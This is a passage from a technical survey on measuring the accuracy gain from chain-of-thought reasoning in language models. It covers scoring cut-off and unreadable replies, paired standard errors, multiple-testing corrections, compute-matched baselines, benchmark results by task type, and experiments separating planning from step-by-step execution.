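
C = f × (accuracy of finished replies) + (1 − f) × (accuracy of cut-off replies).

At 512 tokens, 37.4% of replies finished and 62.6% were cut off. The scorer marked 99.0% of the finished replies and 31.8% of the cut-off replies correct, so overall accuracy was 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9%. The scorer credited some cut-off replies because it searched the unfinished text for a likely answer.

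Dropping the cut-off replies and comparing 99.0% with 93.1% would be wrong, because the model tends to finish sooner on easier questions and the 99.0% therefore describes an easier set. A fixed limit also distorts comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B writes longer chains and finished only 0.7% of its replies within 512 tokens. It was more accurate than the smaller Qwen3-8B with the mode off, but scored only 18.4% with the mode on, far below Qwen3-8B.

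Evaluators can raise the token limit until nearly every reply finishes, but a few may never finish. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) allowed five models 4,096 tokens per question on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of replies were still unfinished, mainly because the model had begun repeating itself.

Another option is to make the model answer when it reaches the token limit. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, did this by closing the reasoning block and writing "Final Answer:" for the model to complete. Nearly every reply then contains an answer, and C measures what the model can do with that amount of reasoning.

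### Finding and scoring the answer

A direct answer may be a single number, while a chain of thought can contain dozens of numbers and several abandoned answers, so the scorer needs a rule for picking out the final answer. Strict rules, which require a specific format, and lenient rules, which don't, can both fail. For example, if a reply ends "She has 9 apples, up from 3", a scorer that takes the last number will record 3 instead of 9.

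The choice of answer-extraction rule can affect the score more than the choice of model. Jo and colleagues scored Qwen3-32B at 3.3% on GSM8K with a rule that recognised only a few exact phrases, such as "The answer is". Accepting more phrasings raised the score to 89.6%. They got the highest score, 95.0%, by giving the model its own reply, turning the reasoning mode off, and having it continue from "Answer:".

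A poor extraction rule usually lowers C more than D, because direct answers are easier to read. On MMLU, Jo and colleagues took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as the direct answer, so there was no text to interpret. Qwen3-32B scored 78.4% this way. With reasoning, it scored 82.1% under the best of their extraction rules and 87.1% when they asked the model to restate its answer. The same reasoning therefore gave a gap of 3.7 or 8.7 points, depending on how they obtained the final answer.

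When the two methods disagreed, human readers agreed with the restated answer far more often than with the rule's answer. But restating gives the model another chance to answer, so it may supply an answer that its reasoning never reached.

Lenient rules can also credit wrong answers, so evaluators need to check a sample by hand. Ariel and colleagues had human raters read 215 replies that their lenient scorer accepted and their strict scorer rejected. The raters judged 98.1% of them correct, which suggests that the strict scorer was mostly penalising format. That figure applies to rules written for particular benchmarks and might not hold elsewhere. Sprague and colleagues adjusted their scorer for each dataset and model to keep the number of unreadable replies low.

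Unreadable and cut-off replies leave the same kind of uncertainty about C that rejected replies leave about D. Suppose a model using chain of thought gets 300 of 400 questions right and 70 wrong, and the other 30 replies are cut off. C is 75% if those 30 count as wrong, but it could have been as high as 82.5% if the model had finished them. If D is 45%, the gap is between 30 and 37.5 points. An evaluator who instead drops the 30 questions has to drop them from both conditions.

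### Computing the gap and its standard error

Take the same 400 questions and count the 30 cut-off replies as wrong. Sorting the questions by their result in each condition gives four groups:

| | Direct right | Direct wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought right | 170 | 130 | 300 |
| Chain of thought wrong | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 180 | 220 | 400 |

Chain-of-thought accuracy C is 300/400 = 75% and direct-answer accuracy D is 180/400 = 45%, so the gap is 30 points. The 260 questions with the same result in both conditions cancel out. If b questions are right only with chain of thought and c are right only with direct answers, the gap over n questions is (b − c)/n, which here is (130 − 10)/400.

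Another 400 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different gap. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing it from the difference on each question whenever both scores come from the same questions. Here the difference is +1 for b questions, −1 for c questions and 0 for the rest. The average squared difference is (b + c)/n, and subtracting the square of the average difference gives the variance. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives

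SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With these numbers, SE = √(140 − 36)/400 = 10.2/400, or about 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 25 to 35 points.

Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions gives a larger standard error:

√(0.75 × 0.25/400 + 0.45 × 0.55/400) ≈ 3.3 points.

Pairing helps because questions that are hard in one condition tend to be hard in the other, and subtracting question by question removes that shared variation. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 670 questions per condition for the same precision. Readers cannot work out the paired error from C and D alone, so a report should also give b and c.

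With only 33 problems, HMMT gives an imprecise estimate of the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model solved 13 problems without the step-by-step instruction and 20 with it, a gap of 21.2 points. The standard error is smallest if the model solved the same 13 problems again plus seven more. Even then, it is 7.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 7 to 35 points. The interval would be wider if the model missed any of the original 13 with the instruction.

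A model that chooses tokens with some randomness may answer the same question differently each time, which adds another source of error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this from the variation due to the choice of questions. Averaging several replies per question reduces only the variation between replies, but that was usually the larger part when Wang compared pairs of models. In an example with 164 programming problems and models scoring around 50%, a difference had to reach 11 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Pairing lowered this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging lowered it to between 2 and 4. The gain may be smaller when comparing chain of thought with direct answers, because question difficulty may be less correlated between the two conditions.

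If an evaluator collects ten replies to each of 400 questions, they should average the replies to each question and compute the standard error across the 400 averages, because the 4,000 replies are not independent. Related questions should be grouped for the same reason. Miller gives the example of MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, compared with 1.62 when he grouped the versions of each problem. Such mistakes seem to be common, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

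Removing the randomness can change the accuracy itself. In another of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of answering correctly varies evenly from one third to one across the questions. It scores 67% on average when it samples its answers and 75% when it always picks the likelier one. If an evaluator used sampling for chain of thought and the likeliest token for direct answers, a difference like this would shift the gap by 8 points, regardless of any effect of reasoning.

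### Other measures of the gain

The four groups can also be summarised by the net percentage of direct-answer errors that reasoning removes. In terms of accuracy, this is (C − D)/(100 − D). In the example, the model made 220 errors with direct answers and 100 with chain of thought. Reasoning fixed 130 errors and introduced 10, for a net reduction of 120/220, or about 55%.

The odds ratio compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in the two conditions. The odds are 300/100 = 3 with chain of thought and 180/220 = 0.82 with direct answers, so the odds ratio is about 3.7. For paired data, some statistical software reports b/c = 13, which is also called an odds ratio but uses only the questions answered correctly in just one condition.

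The measures can rank the same results differently. The last two rows of the table below assume that the model solves as many questions as in the first row and guesses at random on the rest.

| Case | D | C | Gap | Errors removed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, open-ended | 45% | 75% | 30 | 55% | 3.7 |
| Near the ceiling | 95% | 98% | 3 | 60% | 2.6 |
| Near the floor | 2% | 5% | 3 | 3% | 2.6 |
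| Worked example, four options | 58.8% | 81.3% | 22.5 | 55% | 3.0 |
| Worked example, two options | 72.5% | 87.5% | 15 | 55% | 2.7 |

When D is close to 100%, the gap must be small however much reasoning helps. At D = 95%, it can't exceed 5 points. The share of errors removed adjusts for this, but it then depends on very few questions and is sensitive to mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong for 2% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly with reasoning scores 98%. With D = 95%, the share of errors removed comes out as 60%, even though reasoning removed every real error.

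Near the floor, the share of errors removed is almost the same as the gap, and the odds ratio becomes unstable. Suppose C is 50% on 400 questions. The odds ratio is 399 if the model gets one question right when answering directly, 199 if it gets two right, and undefined if it gets none right. A small gap near the floor may only mean that the questions are too hard for the model even with reasoning.

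Guessing shrinks the gap because some of the questions that reasoning would have fixed are already right by luck. If a random guess is right with probability g, the gap is multiplied by 1 − g, so an evaluator can correct for guessing by dividing the measured gap by 1 − g. With four options, g is 0.25, and a measured gap of 22.5 points becomes 22.5/0.75 = 30 points. Guessing doesn't change the share of errors that reasoning removes, because it reduces the errors in both conditions by the same proportion.

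The correction assumes that the model either can answer a question without guessing or picks an option at random. If the model can rule out some options, the correction overestimates how many questions it can answer without guessing. The correction also fails if chain-of-thought replies that are cut off count as wrong, while the direct condition forces the model to choose an option every time. On those questions, lucky guesses raise D but not C, so the measured gap is too small.

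The gap in points is the most useful figure for someone deciding whether to pay for reasoning, because it is the number of additional correct answers per hundred questions. The other measures are more useful for comparing tasks with very different values of D. Readers can compute all three from C and D, so reporting only the gap leaves out information for no benefit.

### Testing many gaps at once

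Researchers often measure the gap for many models on many datasets. By convention, they call a difference statistically significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when there was no real difference. Testing 14 models on 13 datasets gives 182 comparisons, so about nine would be significant by chance even if reasoning had no effect.

Sprague and colleagues ran 182 significance tests on datasets covering knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning. They used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/182 = 0.00027. This keeps the chance of any false positive across all the tests to at most 5%.

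They tested each gap with a paired bootstrap. For a 400-question dataset, this means drawing 400 questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping each question's two scores together, then recomputing the gap. Repeating this many times shows how much the gap varies. Chain of thought gave a significant benefit in 59 of the comparisons, about 32%.

The correction makes real but modest gains harder to detect. To count as significant, a gap must now be about 3.6 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. With a standard error of 2.5 points, the threshold rises from about 5 points to about 9. The comparisons that failed the test may therefore include real gains of several points, and only their confidence intervals show how large a gain remains plausible.

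### Giving both conditions equal computation

A chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer, so using the same amount of computation in another way might provide part of its advantage. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give both methods equal computation, for example by combining direct answers to several versions of the prompt. On the fraction problem described earlier, the chain of thought used enough tokens for 18 direct answers, from which the evaluator could take a majority vote.

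*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes counting computation in queries, total tokens or money. These measures can give different results. Eighteen direct answers can use as many output tokens as one chain of thought, but they take 18 queries instead of one. Their cost also depends on whether the provider charges for the question once or 18 times.

Wang and colleagues found that elaborate reasoning methods, such as having several copies of a model debate, had looked better than an ordinary chain of thought partly because they used more tokens. Sampling many ordinary chains within the same token budget and taking the most common answer usually matched or beat these methods. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports a similar result for two methods in which a model criticises and revises its own work, using models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. *Does Thinking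 More always Help?* (2025) reports that splitting 16,000 tokens among several chains gave about 22% higher accuracy than repeatedly prompting the model to extend one chain.

Voting is less promising for direct answers. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.6, a majority of five independent answers is right 68% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the majority is right only 32% of the time, and adding more votes lowers that further. Voting therefore raises D mainly on questions where the right answer is already the model's most likely one. One attempt can't use another's intermediate results, so voting should do little to close a gap that comes from serial steps, though it could easily erase a gap of one or two points.

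Another way to match the conditions is to give both the same token limit, but this can favour shorter reasoning. Ma and colleagues compared full reasoning with replies whose reasoning block they had closed in advance. With about 700 tokens on problems from the 2023 AMC, a school mathematics competition, the shorter method scored 51.3% and full reasoning 28.9%. On their mathematics and coding benchmarks, full reasoning was ahead at around 3,500 tokens when each method had a single attempt. The shorter method still wrote out a solution, so these results show which length of reasoning suits a given budget but don't measure the accuracy of direct answers.

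A company with a fixed budget should compare the best accuracy it can get from direct answers with the best it can get from reasoning at the same price. Matching budgets makes less sense in research on unwritten reasoning, because a vote over 18 direct answers would measure the combined result of 18 separate attempts.

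## What benchmark comparisons show across kinds of task

Sprague and colleagues surveyed the published results in 2024 and then tested 14 models themselves. Their study is a major reason many researchers think chain of thought helps with mathematics and symbol manipulation but does little for other tasks. The models they tested are now old, the strongest being GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and none had a built-in reasoning mode. The findings therefore apply to ordinary chat models prompted to reason, and results may differ for models trained to reason.

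### Published comparisons up to 2024

Sprague and colleagues automatically searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing and found 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice. They kept the 110 that tested the same model on the same dataset with and without chain of thought, which gave 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. They excluded models fine-tuned to write chains of thought, models with access to tools, and methods that run a model several times. When a paper tried several prompts, they took the best result for each condition.

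They then sorted the tasks into 14 categories by their descriptions, ignoring the results. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking a coin through a series of flips), 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. It raised average accuracy from 45.5% to 56.9% across these three categories, and from 56.1% to 56.8% across all the others. They do not count that 0.7-point difference as a benefit, because reasoning uses more computation.

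Some tasks outside the three categories also showed large gains, and several of these involve formal steps. One spatial task depends on counting steps. A set of moral questions in MMLU asks about two situations at once, so the model has to combine two answers. Other cases fit this pattern less well, such as rating dialogue quality or getting a model to state its confidence.

Explaining exceptions this way is risky because almost any multi-step task can look symbolic once it has shown a gain. Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it maps onto a natural and widely accepted formal system. Multiplying 12 by 4 qualifies, but working out where on a river to hold a cup to catch water does not. They accept that many tasks fall in between, and the definition gives no firm prediction for those tasks.

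### Twenty datasets and 14 models

Their own experiments used consistent prompts for every model, unlike the published results. The direct prompts requested an immediate answer but did not enforce one. Even so, the answers began within the first 60 characters on average, which leaves little room for written reasoning. The table shows average accuracy across the 14 models and the share of direct-answer errors that reasoning removed.

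| Kind of task | Direct (D) | Chain of thought (C) | Gap | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 | 36% |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 | 20% |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 | 16% |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 | 5% |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 | 4% |

"Soft reasoning" covers questions in ordinary language that take more than a simple inference, such as reading comprehension and solving a fictional murder.

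Sprague and colleagues report that chain-of-thought raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on the MATH competition problems. Their full results include slightly larger gains, 67.2 points for Qwen 2 7B on GSM8K and 45.3 for GPT-4o Mini on MATH. GPT-4o's accuracy changed by less than a point on each of three tests of everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA, PIQA and SIQA).

Leaving out GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions with four options, raises the average gap in mathematics to about 37 points. All 14 models scored between 18% and 29% on GPQA in both conditions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The best score with chain of thought was 28.3%, from Llama 2 7B, one of the weakest models in the study. GPT-4o scored lower, more likely because of the prompts or the scoring than because the questions were difficult.

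Averages by category can also mislead in the opposite direction. Logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, are highly formal, yet chain of thought added only about 2 points on average. No model got more than 38.3% right even with reasoning. The models were too weak at the puzzles for their written reasoning to help much, so the small gap is weak evidence of whether good reasoning would help.

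The averages also hide differences between strong and weak models. On soft reasoning, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both gained 8.1 points, four times the average, while Qwen 2 7B lost 5.0. So even in 2024, the strongest models benefited noticeably from chain-of-thought on tasks outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning.

### Tracing the gain on MMLU to an equals sign

Chain of thought raised accuracy on MMLU by an average of 3.2 points across the 14 models, but this average does not show which questions benefited. To find out, Sprague and colleagues separated questions by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign, which they used as a rough marker of mathematics.

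If a share p of the questions contain an equals sign, and the gap is G₁ on those questions and G₀ on the rest, then

overall gap = p × G₁ + (1 − p) × G₀.

Suppose chain of thought raises accuracy by 15 points on the 20% of questions that contain an equals sign, and by 0.2 points on the other 80%. The overall gain is 3.0 + 0.16 = 3.16 points, and the questions with an equals sign account for 95% of it. In the real MMLU results, questions with an equals sign account for as much as 95% of the gain. On the remaining questions, direct answers were almost as accurate as chain of thought.

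This method can reveal calculation in subjects that don't sound mathematical. Business was among the subjects where reasoning removed the most errors, and many of its questions required calculations about money.

However, the model's own behaviour partly determines how the test classifies a question, because an equals sign in the response is enough to count the question as mathematical. Some questions can be answered either by recalling a fact or by working it out, and these count as mathematical only if the model writes an equation. The test is good evidence that the gain on MMLU comes with written calculation, but weaker evidence about which questions would benefit if a model reasoned in some other way.

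### Exceptions among the language tasks

Sprague and colleagues found 59 statistically significant gains on knowledge, commonsense and soft reasoning tasks. Of these, 26 came from MMLU and its harder version, MMLU Pro, ten from StrategyQA and six from MuSR.

StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, which requires knowing when he lived and when laptops appeared. The questions are designed to reward breaking a problem into steps, but the gains from chain-of-thought went mostly to weaker models. Mistral 7B improved from 55.8% to 66.1%, whereas GPT-4o fell from 85.5% to 84.5%. The steps are easy to carry out once the model has identified them, which may be why stronger models don't need to write them down. Small gaps on this benchmark deserve little weight because it is sensitive to prompt wording, as the 44-point swing in Kojima and colleagues' results showed.

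MuSR, a set of stories with clues scattered through them, is a more serious exception. Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.8% to 87.6% on the murder mysteries, where the model has to work out which suspect had a motive, the means and an opportunity. On questions about where characters would look for objects, accuracy rose from 45.3% to 67.6%. Sprague and colleagues describe MuSR as partly symbolic because a formal rule underlies each story. But the model has to apply that rule to ordinary prose using a good deal of common sense, and the gains are larger than on many purely symbolic datasets.

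The third part of MuSR, assigning people to tasks, shows how a prompt can hide the benefit of chain-of-thought. The table compares the gap with no examples in the prompt to the gap with one solved example.

| Model | Gap without an example | Gap with one example |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −6.4 | +35.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.6 | +25.6 |
| Qwen 2 72B | −8.8 | −10.4 |

Sprague and colleagues attribute the change to the last step, which is hard to describe in an instruction but clear from an example. They treat this dataset as a special case because, on other datasets, examples rarely changed which tasks benefited from chain-of-thought. But it shows that a model can fail to benefit from reasoning simply because the prompt does not make clear what kind of reasoning the task needs.

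Chain of thought did not help on some other language tasks with several steps. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, average accuracy was about a point lower with chain of thought, and Ariel and colleagues later found a negligible gap on HotpotQA. Combining two or three facts already in the prompt may take few enough serial steps that a model can do it in a single forward pass.

### Planning as a test of the rule

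Sprague and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule out contamination and that they tested long-horizon planning only through some questions in one benchmark. This limited coverage matters because chain of thought ought to help with planning, which is formal and has many serial steps.

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested chain-of-thought prompting on Blocksworld, a planning problem that involves rearranging stacks of blocks one move at a time. They varied the number of blocks and how closely the worked examples matched the test problems. Chain of thought substantially improved accuracy only when the examples were very specific to the type of problem, and the improvement shrank quickly as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples.

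The models seem to have copied the pattern of the examples rather than learned a general procedure, which they should have been able to apply to taller stacks, at least up to some height. A task's symbolic structure therefore doesn't guarantee a large accuracy gap, because the model also has to carry out the steps correctly. This limit applies to prompted reasoning in models from 2024, and later models trained to reason may well do better.

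### Tasks on which reasoning lowers accuracy

In Sprague and colleagues' averages, chain of thought yields roughly no gain on the kinds of task where it helps least. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks where it lowers performance. They took six tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they think in words, and adapted them for models. Chain of thought clearly lowered performance on three of them.

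In the first, a model sees 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules and has to decide whether a new string follows the same rules. Half the new strings do, and the rest have one letter changed. Across 4,400 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% with direct answers to 64.4% with chain of thought. Claude 3 Opus lost 8.0 points and Llama 3.1 70B lost 8.8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 1.8 points, which was not significant.

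The most quoted result from this experiment, a drop of 36.3 points, comes from comparing two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7% on 440 of the questions, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% on the same questions without reasoning. Liu and colleagues compared the two models because they could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning. Some of the drop may come from other differences between the models, so the 23.1-point loss for GPT-4o is better evidence of what reasoning does.

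The second task was recognising a face among five candidates with identical written descriptions. All six image-reading models did worse with chain of thought, by 2.0 to 14.4 points, although the smallest loss was not significant. A written description can't separate faces that share the same hair, eyes and age group, so reasoning in words may draw the model away from the visual details that distinguish them.

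In the third task, a model had to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the group correctly for eight of the ten vehicles, while the licence plate identified every vehicle individually. When answering directly, GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list to get every vehicle right. With chain of thought it needed 12.5, and it often failed to do so within the limit of 15. It typically settled at eight out of ten, the score it would get by relying on that one feature and ignoring the exceptions.

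When Liu and colleagues explicitly told the model to match licence plates, chain of thought did as well as direct answering. The loss therefore came from how the model reasoned, and a better instruction could remove it. Similar guidance in the letter-string task helped only a little.

The other three tasks gave mixed results. On one set of problems that asked whether two statements contradicted each other, chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. It made no significant difference on a task about tilting glasses of water. It usually helped models choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on one version of the apartment task fell from 42% to 6%, but mostly because it often failed to return an answer after reasoning, a formatting failure of the kind described earlier.

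To check whether chance could explain their 50 results, Liu and colleagues compared them with 100,000 random samples from 378 of Sprague and colleagues' comparisons. None of the samples had as large an average loss in accuracy. Psychology is evidently a good guide to where reasoning may do harm, but Liu and colleagues chose tasks where they expected harm, so their results can't be used to estimate how common it is.

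Work from 2026 suggests that reasoning can still lower accuracy on some tasks, even in models trained to reason. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, reports that extended thinking helped with questions about what people mean in social situations. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics and on trick questions about wording, where further reasoning sometimes led the model away from a correct first answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that long reasoning is associated with failure on questions about what other people believe or intend, and that moderate amounts work best.

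Length on its own is weak evidence that extra reasoning causes failures, because models tend to write more on questions they find hard. But limiting reasoning tokens reduced the failures in the second study, which suggests that the extra reasoning contributed to them. In the same study, models often started from the answer options and looked for a justification. They did better when they were made to reason first and compare their answer with the options afterwards. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises and then falls as chains get longer. Comparing accuracy only with reasoning on and off can't show this pattern, since accuracy may be highest at a setting in between.

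### Newer models on health data

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WearableQA*, tested 14 models on 4,084 questions about data from fitness trackers. Each question comes with up to 500 days of one person's measurements, such as heart rate, sleep and steps, and has ten answer options. The two prompts were identical except for the final instruction, which either asked for step-by-step reasoning or for a single letter. A selection of the results:

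| Model | Direct (D) | Chain of thought (C) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.6% | 60.2% | 19.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.0% | 50.6% | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.5% | 51.2% | 17.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 35.7% | 42.5% | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.2% | 29.2% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 72.9% | 1.6 |

Three leading models gained nearly 20 points from chain-of-thought on questions about health measurements. Two thirds of the questions require a calculation, such as finding a trend or the pair of signals that move together most closely, and the rest require a medical interpretation. Lee and colleagues do not report the gap separately for the two groups, so the gain could come almost entirely from the calculation questions.

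Another of their experiments supports this. When GPT-5.4 could run Python code, its accuracy rose from 45.0% to 72.9% on the calculation questions, but only from 63.5% to 68.1% on the interpretation questions. The benchmark therefore seems to extend Sprague and colleagues' pattern to a practical setting rather than contradict it. An evaluator who judged by the subject alone would have wrongly expected little benefit.

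The small gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro needs a different explanation. Its direct answers were more accurate than any other model's chain-of-thought answers, on questions that can require correlating months of measurements. Lee and colleagues requested direct answers but did not enforce them, so the model may have reasoned in a separate block before answering. That seems more likely than the model answering this accurately without writing out any reasoning, but the accuracy figures alone are not enough to confirm it.

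The results also show that prompting is still worthwhile for some recent models. Meincke and colleagues had found the step-by-step instruction less valuable, both for reasoning models and for older ones. The older models gained modestly on average but sometimes missed questions they would otherwise have got right. Meincke and colleagues compared the instruction with a model's usual behaviour, whereas WearableQA compares it with a request for only the answer letter. A model that reasons by default can therefore gain almost nothing in the first comparison and a lot in the second.

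### Newer models on astronomical images

*AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasoning modes themselves on a task with little explicit calculation. The models received 1,500 alerts from a telescope survey, each with three small images and 19 measurements, and had to classify each alert as a supernova, an active galactic nucleus (the bright core of a galaxy), a variable star, an asteroid or a false detection. There were 300 alerts of each type.

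With reasoning mode on, Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 48.9% to 60.6%, Qwen3.5-397B from 35.0% to 44.3%, and GPT-5.4 from 43.7% to 51.1%. Each gain was more than four standard errors from zero.

These gains measure what trained reasoning adds to a short written explanation, not to a direct answer. In both conditions, the models had to write down their evidence, their preferred interpretation and an alternative before naming the type. With the mode off, the three models' replies averaged between 446 and 652 tokens, depending on the model. A comparison with forced direct answers could give quite different numbers.

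Reasoning improved the models' accuracy on only some types of object. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when reasoning was turned on.

| Type of alert | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supernova | +4.3 | +24.3 | −38.7 |
| Active galactic nucleus | +1.3 | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| Variable star | −4.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| Asteroid | +54.0 | −5.3 | +63.7 |
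| False detection | +3.7 | +14.7 | +22.3 |
| All alerts | +11.7 | +7.4 | +9.3 |

Asteroids make up a fifth of the alerts, so Claude's 54-point improvement on them contributes 10.8 points of its 11.7-point overall gain. Without reasoning, it recognised only 3.3% of them. Qwen improved even more on asteroids but became much worse at recognising supernovae. If supernovae made up 40% of the alerts and the other four types 15% each, with the same accuracy on each type, Qwen's overall gain of 9.3 points would become a loss of about 2.7.

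Another reason for caution is that the reference labels come from an automated classifier that astronomers use to sort alerts. A higher score means closer agreement with that classifier, which is probably right most of the time but not always.

Among the smaller models, Qwen3.5-35B gained 1.2 points with reasoning and Qwen3.5-4B lost 13.9. Chen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of reasoning grows with the model's capacity, though they note that many of the 4B model's replies were cut off. With reasoning on, only 317 of its 1,500 replies were usable, compared with 1,367 with reasoning off. The 35B model had 967 usable replies with reasoning on and 1,485 with it off. Because missing answers counted as wrong, both measured changes are too low, and the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of the 20,000-token limit.

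### Whether "mathematics and symbols only" still holds

For prompted reasoning, the pattern has held up reasonably well on average. In Ariel and colleagues' tests, the much newer Qwen4-Max still had large forced gaps on competition mathematics and BIG-Bench Hard but a small one on HotpotQA. But the word "only" was always too strong, given the 2024 gains on MuSR's stories.

Even within mathematics, a task's subject predicts the size of the gap less well than it used to. In Sprague and colleagues' tests, models solved an average of 84% of GSM8K problems with reasoning and 32% without it, a gap of 52 points. The same problems were easy enough for Qwen4-Max that it solved about 90% of them directly, so reasoning could add little.

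The evidence that reasoning helps beyond mathematical and symbolic tasks is stronger for trained reasoning than for prompting, but it rests on fewer results. AstroAlertBench shows substantial gains on a task that is not obviously mathematical or symbolic, even over a baseline that already includes some written reasoning. Yet reasoning added very little for the specialized forecasting model. The largest gains are still in mathematics, where GPT-5.6 Sol gained more than six times as much from its reasoning mode at high effort as from a step-by-step instruction. A small gain from prompting therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much a model can gain from trained reasoning.

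What a task requires is a better guide than its subject to whether reasoning will help. Reasoning tends to help when the answer depends on intermediate results that the model can state accurately in words but cannot work out in a forward pass. That description covers most mathematics, much of the fitness data, and the murder mysteries. It excludes questions the model can answer from memory, faces that words can't tell apart, and plans whose steps the model gets wrong. However, this explanation fits the results after the fact, and no one has yet tested it by comparing trained reasoning with forced direct answers on a range of subjects as wide as Sprague and colleagues' 20 datasets.

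## Testing what in the reasoning produces the gain

Unlike a direct answer, a chain of thought gives a model a plan, a record of intermediate results that it can read back, and additional computation from each extra token. The accuracy gap measures their combined effect. To separate them, researchers supply one without the others and see how much of the gap remains.

### Separating the plan from the calculation

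Sprague and colleagues divide solving a mathematics or logic problem into planning and execution. Planning turns the question into a formal specification of the quantities and how they are related. Execution works through the specification to an answer. For the cafeteria problem described earlier, a plan could be a two-line program, `left = 23 - 20` and `total = left + 6`, with neither value calculated yet.

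They compared five settings, all with worked examples in the prompt:

- **Direct answer:** the model states the answer at once.
- **Chain of thought:** the model reasons in the usual way and then answers.
- **Plan, then direct answer:** the model writes a plan and states the answer without working through it.
- **Plan, then chain of thought:** the model writes a plan and works through it step by step.
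- **Plan, then tool:** the model writes a plan and a separate program executes it.

For mathematics, the plans were Python programs and the tool was a Python interpreter. The datasets were GSM8K and GSM8K-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K with larger ones. For logic, the plans were statements in formal logic and the tool was Z3, an automated theorem prover. The datasets were FOLIO and ContextHub, which put logic problems into words. These are the mathematics results for two of the models:

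| Setting | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K-Hard | GPT-4o Mini, GSM8K | GPT-4o Mini, GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.1% | 4.4% | 32.8% | 12.3% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 19.6% | 5.5% | 39.3% | 17.4% |
| Plan, then chain of thought | 78.7% | 32.4% | 92.0% | 51.5% |
| Chain of thought | 86.4% | 32.4% | 94.2% | 52.2% |
| Plan, then tool | 80.3% | 57.9% | 90.5% | 70.4% |

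If P is the accuracy with a plan and a direct answer, and E is the accuracy with a plan and step-by-step execution, the total gain over direct answering splits into two parts:

E − D = (P − D) + (E − P).

GPT-4o Mini gains a total of 59.2 points on GSM8K. The plan contributes 6.5 of them and step-by-step execution contributes the other 52.7, or 89%. For Llama, the plan subtracts 0.5 points and execution adds 59.1.

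Llama scored low with a plan and a direct answer because, on most questions, it could write down what to calculate but couldn't carry out the calculation without writing the intermediate results. When it had to answer straight after writing a plan, 19.6% of its answers were correct, compared with 80.3% when Python ran its plans. The prompts for the two settings differed somewhat, so the plans may not have been identical, but a difference of 60 points is too large to attribute to that.

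Larger numbers make execution a problem even for written reasoning. On GSM8K-Hard, Python beat chain of thought by 25.5 points for Llama and 18.2 for GPT-4o Mini. On the original GSM8K, three of the four models for which Sprague and colleagues give full figures did slightly better with chain of thought than with Python.

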